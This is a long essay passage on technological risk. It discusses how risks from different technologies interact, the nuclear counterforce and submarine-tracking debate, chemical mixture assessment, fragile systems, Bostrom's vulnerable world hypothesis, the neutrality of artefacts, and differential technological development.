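An interaction is positive if the technologies' combined risk is greater than the sum of their separate risks, and negative if it is smaller. For example, a smoke alarm reduces the risk from a candle in the same house.

Even independent risks don't add up exactly. If two technologies each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent, not 20, because addition double-counts the 1 per cent chance that both do. With risks of 1 per cent, the discrepancy is only a hundredth of a percentage point, much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Adding is therefore a good approximation for small, independent risks.

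### The safe first strike

Bostrom's "safe first strike" depends on an interaction between technologies. By the mid-1960s both superpowers were reasonably sure that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and strategists widely believe that this made the arms race more stable. Submarines helped especially, since an attacker had little hope of sinking all of them at the start. Keeping bombers in the air instead was expensive and made accidents more likely, and building many missiles in hardened silos could protect one country but also give it the means to disarm the other.

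Technology that made missile submarines easy to track would be harmless in a world without nuclear weapons, but not in one that relied on submarines for deterrence. In an illustration with invented figures, nuclear weapons alone carry a risk of 1 per cent a year, tracking alone carries none, and both together carry 3 per cent. Adding the separate risks gives only 1 per cent, so the interaction accounts for the other 2 percentage points.

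It isn't obvious how much of the 3 per cent is due to tracking, because the answer depends on what one wants to know.

| What one wants to know | Tracking | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it adds if it comes first | 0 points | 1 point |
| The risk it adds if it comes second | 2 points | 3 points |
| The average over both orders | 1 point | 2 points |

The average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. With two technologies, it gives each one its separate risk plus half of the interaction.

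A government that already has nuclear weapons, and is deciding whether to fund research on tracking, needs to know that tracking would add 2 points of risk. Tracking would add 0 points only if the world had no nuclear weapons. The Shapley value of 1 point doesn't describe the effect of tracking in either case, and a government that relied on it would underestimate the added risk by half. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing responsibility. For example, if the developers of both technologies had to insure the world against war, charging them for 2 and 3 points would make them pay for 5 points of risk when there are only 3, because each would be paying for the whole interaction. Charging them by their Shapley values would make them pay for 3 points in total.

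The shares also depend on how one counts technologies. If tracking needs a new sensor and new software, each useless without the other, someone could list three technologies (nuclear weapons, the sensor and the software) instead of two. The interaction of 2 points then requires all three, so each gets a third of it. The sensor and software together now account for 1.33 points, whereas tracking as a single item accounted for 1. The total risk is still 3 per cent, and tracking would still add 2 points to a world with nuclear weapons. Vague boundaries between technologies are therefore a bigger problem for assigning blame than for predicting what a particular decision would do.

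A protective technology can have a negative interaction. In the same illustration, decoys that imitate submarines carry no risk alone and do not reduce the original 1 per cent, but they reduce the risk from 3 to 1.5 per cent in a world with both nuclear weapons and tracking. Their interaction with this pair is −1.5 points. An assessor who looked at decoys by themselves would conclude that they were pointless. With decoys already in place, tracking would add only half a point to the risk instead of 2 points, so the same research proposal could deserve a different answer.

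Nobody could check every combination of technologies. Ten technologies can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, and 30 can form over a billion. Assessors therefore have to guess which technologies are likely to affect one another and treat the risks of the rest as additive.

### Sensors and nuclear deterrence

Scholars disagree about how strongly nuclear weapons and modern sensors interact. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that new technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons so that it can't retaliate. In a short version of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they say a country can make sure some of its weapons survive by putting them behind concrete, hiding them, or having a lot of them.

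Some analysts think more accurate missiles have undermined the protection that hardened silos provide. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and they estimate that by 2017 it had about a 90 per cent chance. If an attacker aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos, an average of 182 silos would have survived in 1985 and 20 in 2017. With two warheads for each silo, about 166 would have survived in 1985 and 2 in 2017, assuming that one miss doesn't make another more likely.

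Better sensors have also made hiding harder. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. American forces now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors to look for such missiles, and can process the data much faster.

Lieber and Press worry most about the interaction between nuclear arms reductions and improvements in sensors, missile defences and conventional weapons. They accept that reductions can save money and improve relations between rivals, but reductions also leave an attacker with fewer targets. If countries reduce their arsenals while improving these other technologies, they may make a disarming strike more tempting. Lieber and Press therefore advise the United States to improve its counterforce abilities and avoid reducing its arsenal, although they admit that improving counterforce could provoke an arms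 race.

The physicist Alvin Saperstein replied that nothing Lieber and Press described threatened missile submarines, which would survive any attack and could retaliate. In the same exchange of letters, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that only the United States and Russia keep a significant fraction of their weapons in silos. They also complained that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in searching without comparing them with improvements in hiding, which in the terms used above means estimating the interaction without including the decoys.

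Lieber and Press answered that rich countries could afford countermeasures but poorer ones would struggle. They added that no submarine is inherently secure, because in some periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. If so, tracking is partly an old technology, and it didn't lead to war, perhaps because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land. Bostrom's scenario therefore needs fragile warheads and undetectable launches as well as tracking.

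Later work on submarines mostly supports the critics. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) argues that countries can use the sensors and underwater drones that hunt enemy submarines to protect their own. Protection is easier because a navy can install and maintain equipment much more cheaply near its own coast than across a distant ocean. China and Russia already keep their missile submarines in defended waters close to home, while American ones hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open sea. Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies most often mentioned in this debate and finds that only one, the use of artificial intelligence to process sound from passive sonar, could improve detection. Sanchez expects that improvement to be gradual and considers a serious threat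 to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) forecasts the opposite, that the oceans will likely be transparent by the 2050s. Its forecast comes from a model that combines people's judgments about many pieces of evidence, and the model's makers call it inherently subjective. Stefanick's and Sanchez's forecasts also rest on judgment, but they compare hiding with searching, as Carr and MacDonald had asked, so they are probably the better guide for submarines. A country that depends on silos can take little reassurance from them.

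This debate also shows that an interaction between technologies can either increase or reduce risk. Underwater sensors increase the risk if an attacker has them and reduce it if they protect the submarines. Even a complete list of technologies wouldn't be enough to calculate the risk without knowing who has them and where.

### Mixtures of chemicals

Toxicologists can measure the combined effect of several chemicals in a controlled experiment, which nobody can do for nuclear deterrence. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva and colleagues (2002) tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. They used yeast engineered to respond to oestrogen, and first found the highest concentration of each chemical that had no observable effect. They then mixed all eight at concentrations well below that level, adjusting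 the amounts for each chemical's strength so that no single one would dominate, and found that the mixture had a substantial effect.

Silva and colleagues also compared ways of predicting a mixture's effect from tests of the single chemicals. An example with invented numbers illustrates how the main methods differ. Suppose that the eight chemicals are equally strong, that each is present at a dose that alone produces 0.5 per cent of the maximum effect, and that at low doses the effect grows with the square of the dose.

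| Method | Calculation | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effect summation: add the effects | 8 × 0.5% | 4% |
| Independent action: treat the effects as unrelated chances | 1 − 0.995⁸ | 3.9% |
| Concentration addition: add the doses, then find the effect | 8 times the dose has 8² = 64 times the effect | 32% |

Concentration addition treats the mixture as a larger dose of a single chemical. Its predictions agreed very well with the results of the yeast experiment, while the other two methods in the table clearly underestimated the effect. Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish*, also used it to predict accurately the effect of five oestrogenic chemicals on male minnows. Kortenkamp, in *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails*, reviewed a decade of such work and found good evidence that adding doses predicts the combined effects of hormone-disrupting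 chemicals of the same type.

These results are evidence against approving each chemical because it has no effect by itself, but they are fairly encouraging for testing chemicals one at a time. The researchers predicted the mixture's effect from single tests by adding the doses instead of the effects. This works because the chemicals act in a similar way, and it can fail if a mixture also contains something that blocks the response.

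REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, still focuses mostly on individual substances. In 2020 the European Commission proposed a "mixture assessment factor", which would tighten the limits on single chemicals to allow for the others that people encounter. Rudén (2025), in *European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor*, asked the Commission to adopt it on behalf of 250 scientists. In September 2025 the Commission's review board rejected a draft revision of REACH, and in April 2026 the Commission abandoned the revision, according to The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission can still change the law's technical annexes, and in August 2026 its environment department publicized a new proposal from scientists in *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (European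 Commission, 2026). But The National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* notes that EU law doesn't yet require one.

The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* describes a proposed regulatory factor under which all the chemicals would share one "risk cup", an idea the US Environmental Protection Agency developed for pesticides. With five chemicals, the largest possible factor is 5, which would allow each to fill a fifth of the cup. The scientists would start with a smaller factor and revise it as they got more data.

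Four chemicals might each be present at 5 per cent of their safe limits, and a fifth at 90 per cent. Each is legal by itself, but their shares add up to 110 per cent, which is over the 100 per cent limit for the mixture. Dividing each safe limit by 5 would cut the fifth chemical to 20 per cent of its original limit and bring the total down to 40 per cent. Dividing by 1.25 would cut it to 80 per cent and bring the total to 100 per cent, without affecting the other four. A regulator could therefore keep assessing one chemical at a time and still make some allowance for mixtures.

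Adding separately assessed risks would work for technologies only if they had something like a dose in common. Inventions that each make it slightly easier to build a pathogen might qualify. None of them alone would noticeably increase the number of people able to build one, but together they could enable many people to do so. Nuclear weapons and submarine tracking are different because they contribute to the danger in different ways. Tracking poses no risk by itself, so multiplying its separately assessed risk by a safety factor would still give zero.

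### Complex and fragile systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow was concerned with systems that have so many connections that nobody knows in advance which ones matter. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't quickly understand. He called it tightly coupled if one step follows another so fast that people have little time to intervene. Perrow thought that systems with both properties were bound to have serious accidents eventually, however careful people were.

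One of his main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed. A relief valve on the reactor then stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested that it had shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Someone who had tested the pumps, the valve and the light separately could have estimated the chance that each would fail, but would have had trouble foreseeing how the failures would confuse the operators. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, because they can also fail or mislead people.

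Perrow assessed the power station as a whole, but he could still blame a particular technology, and he concluded that people should give up nuclear power. *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, by Manheim, applies a similar argument to the whole economy, which people cannot give up. Manheim suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilization will become so fragile that a shock large enough to destroy it is almost certain. This could happen through the accumulation of beneficial and moderately harmful technologies (white and grey balls), without any one technology that destroys civilization by default (a black ball).

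His example is farming. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers that decide how much to water the corn. If a system needs all its parts, and part i has an independent chance Fᵢ of failing, then the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ).

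If 50 parts each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 39.5 per cent. That is less than the 50 per cent found by adding the separate chances, but far more than the 1 per cent for any single part.

The formula doesn't show that more parts always mean more risk. If every part has an equally reliable backup that fails independently, the system has 100 parts but its risk falls to about 0.5 per cent. If one failure in ten also disables the backup, the risk rises to about 5 per cent. The risk depends mostly on whether the parts can replace one another and whether they fail together.

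Manheim accordingly lists three conditions for collapse:

1. People can't go back to simpler systems, for example because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who knew how to use it have left.
2. Failures are rare enough that people build systems far too complex to maintain or replace before one fails.
3. Failures spread from one system to another, or many systems depend on the same thing.

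He has some evidence for the last of these. Carmakers thought they had several suppliers of metallic paint until the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed the factory where all those suppliers bought their pigment. He also explains why businesses won't fix the problem by themselves. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to spend money preventing losses that would fall on everyone else. Moderate spending on safety could even make things worse in the long run, by preventing the small failures that warn people about fragility while allowing them to build larger systems that can still fail.

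These are good reasons to worry about fragility, but they don't show that collapse is inevitable. A shortage of metallic paint is far less serious than the end of civilization, and Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. Trade also reduces some risks, since a country that has lost its harvest can buy food from another. Computer networks are highly connected but not especially fragile, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. Manheim replies that this protects them only against the failures engineers expect. He adds that several species in an ecosystem can often do the same job, whereas the backup for a machine is usually an identical machine with the same defects. That is a fair point, but it also suggests that people could reduce fragility by using more varied backups.

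There is some statistical evidence that large risks affect one another. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi et al., 2018) models the risks in the World Economic Forum's annual reports, such as food crises and infrastructure failures. Each risk can become active by itself or be set off by an active risk linked to it. For example, if a risk has a 2 per cent chance of starting by itself, and three active risks linked to it each have a 5 per cent chance of setting it off, its chance of becoming active is about 16 per cent. The paper also describes an earlier test against 60 alternatives, in which the model fitted the historical record better than versions without links between risks.

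The same research found that if no new risks start by themselves, the chance that a chain of failures continues falls exponentially with time. Chains therefore tend to die out, which doesn't fit well with the idea that collapse is inevitable. But the model is based on a period when civilization didn't collapse, and many of its risks, such as unemployment, aren't technologies. The research is reasonable evidence that risks shouldn't be assessed as though they were unrelated, but its evidence about the worst cases is weak.

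### Whether the hypothesis needs black balls

Manheim argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if somebody proved that a black ball was impossible. He is right, since the hypothesis refers only to a set of capabilities. For example, any four of five capabilities might be harmless together, but disaster might be almost certain if people had all five.

A defender of the urn could reply that the combination is an invention, and therefore a black ball. This works for "easy nukes" but not for the safe first strike, which exists as soon as one side can find and destroy all the other side's weapons, even if nobody invented it or wanted it.

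Without the urn, the hypothesis loses the simple argument for believing it. If a ball can be black whatever other technologies people have, they will eventually draw a black one if they keep drawing. But if technologies interact, later inventions can make earlier ones safer, as the decoys did. People have all their technologies at once, including the protective ones, so what matters is whether this growing collection is ever dangerous enough for long enough to cause a disaster. There are far more combinations of technologies than technologies, but that doesn't show that a disaster is bound to happen, because people don't try each combination in isolation.

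The remedy changes too, because the disaster requires all five capabilities and people could prevent it by giving up whichever one they would miss least. A society looking for the single black ball might try to ban the most frightening capability, when it would lose less by giving up a mundane one. People would have much less choice in Manheim's fragile world, where there may be thousands of dependencies and none whose removal would make civilization safe.

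It's also less clear that leaving the semi-anarchic default condition would help there. Manheim points out that better policing and less varied motives wouldn't, since nobody in his scenario intends harm. Global governance could help if the problem is that companies spend too little on backups, because an authority could make them all spend more. But Manheim assumes that some failures will be hard to foresee, and a world government might not foresee them either. Such a world could still satisfy Bostrom's hypothesis as worded, but the surveillance and global authority Bostrom discusses as remedies might not save it.

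## Whether the danger lies in the technology or in the society that has it

In most of Bostrom's other scenarios, better policing or global governance would help, so his black balls are black only in certain societies. His definition of a black ball allows for this, since it includes technologies that destroy civilization only "by default", which a civilization might survive by taking unusual precautions. His definitions of types 1, 2a and 2b also include the semi-anarchic default condition (weak policing, weak global governance and varied motives). The same invention could therefore be black in one world and grey in another.

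### How much depends on the society

The bomb in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario would be much less dangerous in his "High-tech Panopticon", where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers can send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person each year. The bomb would be just as easy to make, but the police might reach the builder in time. Their chances would depend on how long the bomb took to build, how visible the preparations were and how much they looked like innocent activity. A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery would be hard to detect, because somebody assembling those parts could be mending a torch.

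Changing people's motives would help less. Bostrom suggests halving the number of people willing to carry out mass destruction would reduce type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, and the number needed to devastate civilization could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number would prevent devastation only if more than 500 were needed, which is about a tenth of the range on a logarithmic scale. With a million such people and a range up to a million, halving their number would help in only a twentieth of cases.

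Motives matter far more in the "safe first strike", which involves only a few governments. Bostrom thinks this scenario would be much less alarming if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives is less promising in "worse global warming", because so many people would have to change. If people became willing to give up 2 per cent of their income to avoid doing harm, instead of 1 per cent, this would prevent disaster only where the harmful action saved them between 1 and 2 per cent. So a reform that made one black ball harmless might barely reduce the danger from another.

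### The same invention in different places

Bostrom thinks that inventions made elsewhere have destroyed some civilizations, but that no civilization has yet destroyed itself with its own. One example is European ocean travel, which was disastrous for indigenous populations overseas but not for the Europeans. He also thinks better technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* displace the Neanderthals and Denisovans. None of these inventions was a black ball by his definition, which covers only harm to the civilization that invents the technology. A society that worried only about black balls could therefore overlook what its inventions might do to everyone else.

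The ships explain only part of the difference. Europeans carried diseases such as smallpox, which many of them had survived in childhood, to people who had no immunity. They also had guns, horses and governments that wanted colonies. Norse sailors had crossed the Atlantic about five hundred years before Columbus and left without conquering anyone, so the ability to cross an ocean was evidently not enough by itself to cause a catastrophe.

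Nielsen also uses immunity to illustrate why physics and existing technology don't by themselves determine whether a "recipe for ruin" exists. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) adds that the order of invention matters. For example, long-range nuclear missiles would be less of a threat to countries that had built an effective missile shield before several powers deployed such missiles.

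Nielsen's example of a planet with magnesium sand shows how much a technology's danger can depend on its surroundings. A thin layer of magnesium oxide, formed when the atmosphere still contained a little oxygen, protects the grains. Carbon dioxide normally puts fires out, but burning magnesium is hot enough to break it down and release more oxygen. Once somebody lit the sand, the fire would feed itself and could burn the planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry, so the planet might not work as he describes. He suggests that somebody could test the idea on Earth, where the same steps would need careful handling but would pose no significant large-scale risk.

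The sand is neither a technology nor part of the society, so asking whether danger lies in the technology or in the society leaves out the natural surroundings. People can sometimes change those surroundings, for example by vaccinating a population, but they could hardly replace all the sand on a planet.

### Danger as a disposition

One way to make sense of these cases is to treat danger as a disposition, like fragility. A disposition is a property of how something would behave in certain circumstances. A wine glass is fragile even in a cupboard, because it would break if somebody dropped it. People rarely specify the circumstances, since they nearly always involve a fall of about a metre onto a hard floor. The glass might survive a fall onto thick carpet, and on a space station it wouldn't fall.

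An assessment of danger also has to specify who is at risk. A technology is dangerous to certain people, in certain circumstances, if its availability in those circumstances makes serious harm to them likely. European ships were dangerous to some people and not to others. Lighting magnesium is a minor hazard or a catastrophe depending on what is nearby, and the risk from a bomb that is easy to make depends partly on the police.

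The comparison with a glass is imperfect, because a glass owes its fragility mostly to its own structure. Danger is often more like a key's ability to open a door, which the key loses if somebody changes the lock. Similarly, an unchanged virus may stop being dangerous once everyone is immune.

People can still call technologies dangerous while the circumstances stay fixed. A regulator can list dangerous chemicals without describing the country's hospitals, for example. But a list made for one society may be wrong for another. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the chance of devastation over a century from two technologies. Technology X lets lone attackers cause mass destruction, and technology Y gives two rival governments a reason to attack each other.

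| | Weak policing | Strong policing |
|---|---|---|
| Technology X | 40% | 2% |
| Technology Y | 10% | 10% |

A society should worry more about X if its policing is weak and more about Y if its policing is strong, so it would be a mistake for either kind of society to copy the other's ranking.

### When the circumstances change

An invention can also change the circumstances that determine how dangerous it is. Bostrom notes that one attack with an easy bomb would make the idea of such attacks familiar everywhere, and so presumably more tempting. But in his "optimistic" version of the story, people also respond with confiscations and strict surveillance. The risk therefore depends on the society that exists after the invention, and an assessor who considers only present society could badly overestimate or underestimate it.

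For example, an assessor might estimate that a technology carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe per year in a particular society. Even with the same technology and society at the start, the chance of at least one catastrophe over fifty years depends on how that annual risk changes. The chance is 64 per cent if the annual risk stays constant, 32 per cent if people learn to handle the technology and halve the risk every decade, and 94 per cent if the technology gets cheaper and spreads, and the risk grows by half every decade.

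History gives some support to the hopeful version. Nielsen points out that interpersonal violence has declined over the past four centuries, even as science and technology have given individuals much more power. A common explanation is that people have become better at cooperating and built better institutions. He takes this explanation seriously but doesn't think the improvement will continue automatically. The historical record is also limited evidence about black balls, since people could learn from each earlier disaster only because enough of them survived it.

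Each country can judge the danger of a technology for itself if the damage stays local, but when one incident anywhere could harm the whole world, the least careful country matters most. Suppose that 99 countries each have a 0.01 per cent chance per year of releasing a deadly virus, and one country has a 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one release in a year is about 5.9 per cent, and most of it comes from that one country. The low risk of a release in the other 99 countries does little to protect them if the virus crosses borders.

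### Whether artefacts are neutral

Philosophers of technology also disagree about whether artefacts are neutral. Pitt (2014) argues in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* that values belong to people, not to the things they make. The American National Rifle Association uses the slogan in that title against gun control. *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts the slogan with the view that technologies affect a whole way of life, since a society where guns circulate freely "is a different place" from one that controls them strictly.

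In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument that artefacts don't contain values in any interesting sense. Pitt holds that they could do so only if people could find the values by examining the artefacts, and he thinks people can't. He defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates them to act, and he sees nothing like that in a machine. He could find a bridge's height from its plan but not its values, and he asks what colour those values would be and how much they would weigh.

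Winner (1980) claims in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses couldn't pass under them, and that this kept many black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Historians dispute this account, but the bridges could have had that effect whatever Moses intended, and the effect would have lasted long after he left office.

Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if some of its physical features are necessary for a function that serves that value and have no other reasonable justification. This test answers Pitt's demand for evidence, but it will often leave doubtful cases. Miller mentions city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on them. But armrests also help people stand up, so an observer might need to know more about the bench, or about the city council, before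 deciding.

Pitt's argument matters less for technological risk than it may seem to, because something can be dangerous without having any values. People can fall through the ice on a frozen lake, for example, though the lake has no values. Even if Pitt is entirely right about values, it still makes sense to keep some artefacts away from some people. An artefact's danger depends on its circumstances, just as Miller himself thinks its values do. He says a gun drifting through space is neutral, and that if it reached aliens whom it couldn't harm, it wouldn't embody the values it arguably has for humans.

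Guns may also change the people who carry them. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom Miller quotes, argues that a gun turns its holder into a potential gunman and an adversary into a potential victim. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. But Miller carried a rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Two memories can't show how often guns have this effect. If they sometimes do, the user's intentions depend partly on the tool, and blaming only the user misses part of the cause.

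### Nuclear power as a test

Winner makes the broader claim that some technologies require particular political arrangements, or at least fit much better with some than with others. He thinks the atomic bomb is the clearest example, because anyone who has one needs a strict chain of command to control it. He thinks nuclear power may be another example, and discusses warnings that recycling plutonium from used fuel would lead governments, fearing theft, to adopt wiretapping and covert surveillance.

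Nuclear power partly supports both philosophers' views. Pitt's emphasis on users fits the deliberate misuse of a reactor. One government may use a reactor to light homes while another uses an identical one to make plutonium for bombs. But this emphasis doesn't help much in explaining accidents. The operators at Three Mile Island didn't want to damage their reactor, and better intentions wouldn't have helped them discover that a valve was stuck open.

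Reactors also pass Miller's test in at least one respect, because many stand inside a heavy containment building whose main purpose is to keep radioactive material away from people after an accident. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, two other philosophers whom Miller discusses, make the same point about sea dikes, which exist for safety. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no full containment building, so some of the difference in danger between nuclear plants comes from their design.

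Winner's claim that a technology can require a political arrangement looks too strong if it refers to a whole system of government. Democracies and dictatorships have both run nuclear power stations for decades. France has used recycled plutonium in its reactors since the 1980s and is still a democracy. His weaker claim holds up better, since a country with nuclear power needs guards, licences, trained inspectors and some secrecy. How extensive these measures must be depends on the kind of nuclear power. Low-enriched uranium needs less protection from theft than separated plutonium, because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further.

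If Winner is even partly right, "by default" becomes harder to interpret. A sufficiently frightening technology might push a society out of the semi-anarchic default condition by making people accept surveillance they would otherwise have refused. The technology would then be less deadly than it had seemed, but people would have lost some of their freedom. Bostrom's story about easy bombs suggests that this change could come too late, because the political will to act appears only after several cities have been destroyed.

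### Dangerous in nearly every society

Some technologies might be so dangerous that the differences between societies hardly matter. A technology should count as one of these only if it makes devastation extremely likely in nearly every society that people could realistically have when it arrives, including those with good policing, strong global governance and peaceful rulers. This test is close to the "invariably" in Bostrom's definition of a black ball, and much stricter than "by default". The easy bomb might fail it, because a society with enough surveillance could perhaps survive.

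Nielsen has a similar idea, a "dominant" recipe for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against whatever the environment and whatever other technologies people had. His example is a cheap and easy way to make a large black hole on the surface of the Earth, which he thinks is logically possible but implausible. He finds "grey goo" (tiny machines that copy themselves out of control) more plausible, and says that something like it has happened at least twice, when life began and when early organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen. These precedents are rather loose, since both took a very long time and nobody designed them. Nielsen expects people to discover recipes for ruin eventually if existing institutions continue, but he admits that he is relying on intuition and doesn't argue for this in detail.

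Even a dominant recipe does harm only if somebody carries it out. Nielsen thinks the only protection against the black hole would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. A society that managed this would be safe because it would not have the recipe. The claim that the recipe is dangerous in nearly every society should therefore be narrowed to nearly every society that has it.

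Type 0 accidents look like the best candidates for a danger that lies in the technology itself, because Bostrom doesn't mention the semi-anarchic default condition when he defines them. If a physics experiment turned the planet into strange matter, it would kill people under every form of government, and policing wouldn't help because nobody would have meant any harm. But some societies might never run the experiment. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, ordered further calculations, which indicated that it couldn't.

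Bostrom imagines that careful calculations had instead given a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that resolving the question would have taken another ten years. The expected death toll would have been 23 million, 1 per cent of the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, which would have been a strong reason to wait. But the Americans might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom classifies that case as type 2a, since the rivalry would be part of the cause. He reserves type 0 for cases in which people would go ahead even if well coordinated, because they had underestimated the risk.

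This means the danger of a type 0 technology depends on how carefully people check their work, but not on policing, rivalry or malice. Bostrom accepts that more caution could help, as long as less cautious people didn't soon get the same technology. A type 0 technology is therefore dangerous in nearly every society only if almost any society would miss the flaw in the calculations. The error about a lithium isotope before the Castle Bravo test may not have been that hard to find, since the scientists knew the isotope was there.

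## Speeding up safer technologies and delaying dangerous ones

Bostrom thinks delaying a dangerous technology can be valuable even if the delay doesn't prevent it. Ten more years of calculations before the first nuclear test, for example, would have delayed the bomb without preventing it. In 2002 and again in 2019, he argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural threats or other technologies. He calls this principle differential technological development. The 2002 version was about existential risks, which threaten human survival or humanity's long-term potential. In 2019 he extended it to technologies that could devastate civilization without posing an existential risk.

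People can accept this principle even if they think every important technology will exist eventually. Bostrom has proposed roughly that in his technology completion conjecture. If the conjecture is true, nobody can keep a black ball in the urn forever, but people can still change the order in which the balls come out. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages. He thinks that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics in the Americas. This assumes the Europeans would have shared them.

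Nobody could apply the principle to Bostrom's original urn, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He admits that it "doesn't really make sense" there, which is why he gives the balls textures that hint at their colour. The hint doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose an urn holds 10,000 balls and one is black. The black ball has an 80 per cent chance of feeling rough, and any other ball has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who delays every rough ball will probably delay the black one, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Each rough ball has only about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being black. That may be too small a chance to justify banning a thousand inventions, but delaying them does much less harm, since people still get the benefits later.

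### What a delay has to achieve

A delay reduces the risk if it shortens the time people spend exposed to a danger without protection. Let H be the year in which a hazardous technology arrives, P the later year in which people have protection against it, and r the annual chance of catastrophe in between. The chance of a catastrophe before the protection arrives is then

1 − (1 − r)^(P − H).

If the hazard arrives in 10 years, the protection arrives in 20 and r is 2 per cent, this chance is 18.3 per cent. Either delaying the hazard by five years or getting the protection five years sooner would reduce it to 9.6 per cent.

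However, the protection may depend on the same research as the hazard. The next table shows what happens if delaying the hazard by five years also delays the protection.

| Delay to the protection | Years without protection | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9.6% |
| 3 years | 8 | 14.9% |
| 5 years | 10 | 18.3% |
| 7 years | 12 | 21.5% |

In the last case, the policy has made things worse. To benefit from it, people must recognize dangerous research early, slow it more than they slow the protection, and keep this up long enough to matter.

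How long a delay must be to matter depends on the size of the risk. Bostrom says even a month could be important if a technology poses a significant risk every month until defences are ready. He uses this point to answer scientists who say that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't. He says that if a scientist's work really makes no difference to when the discovery happens, it is a waste of time and money and should stop anyway.

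If protection is impossible, or much harder to develop than the hazard, a delay may only postpone the disaster. Bostrom accepts that his principle doesn't solve this problem, though he adds that many people would still prefer a disaster to happen after they and their loved ones are dead.

### Recognizing danger early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes early recognition difficult. A new technology is easy to change, but people can't yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time they discover them, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs fit this pattern well, because nobody knew they threatened the ozone layer until a large industry had grown around them.

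*The Social Control of Technology* treats knowledge and control as parts of one problem, but one can exist without the other. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, recommends considering them separately to identify the technologies that will be hardest to manage. The atomic bomb, for example, was easy to recognize as dangerous but hard to stop.

Experts can miss a danger even when their job is to look for one. Sandberg describes the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop stealth bombers.

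The physicist David Deutsch gives a more general reason for doubt in an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. He says that the future of civilization is unpredictable because it depends on knowledge that people don't have yet. Somebody forecasting energy production in 1900 couldn't have included nuclear power, since predicting the discovery in enough detail would have meant making it. Even someone who knew that nuclear power was coming might have wrongly predicted no global warming, because they wouldn't have foreseen that the environmental movement would oppose nuclear power.

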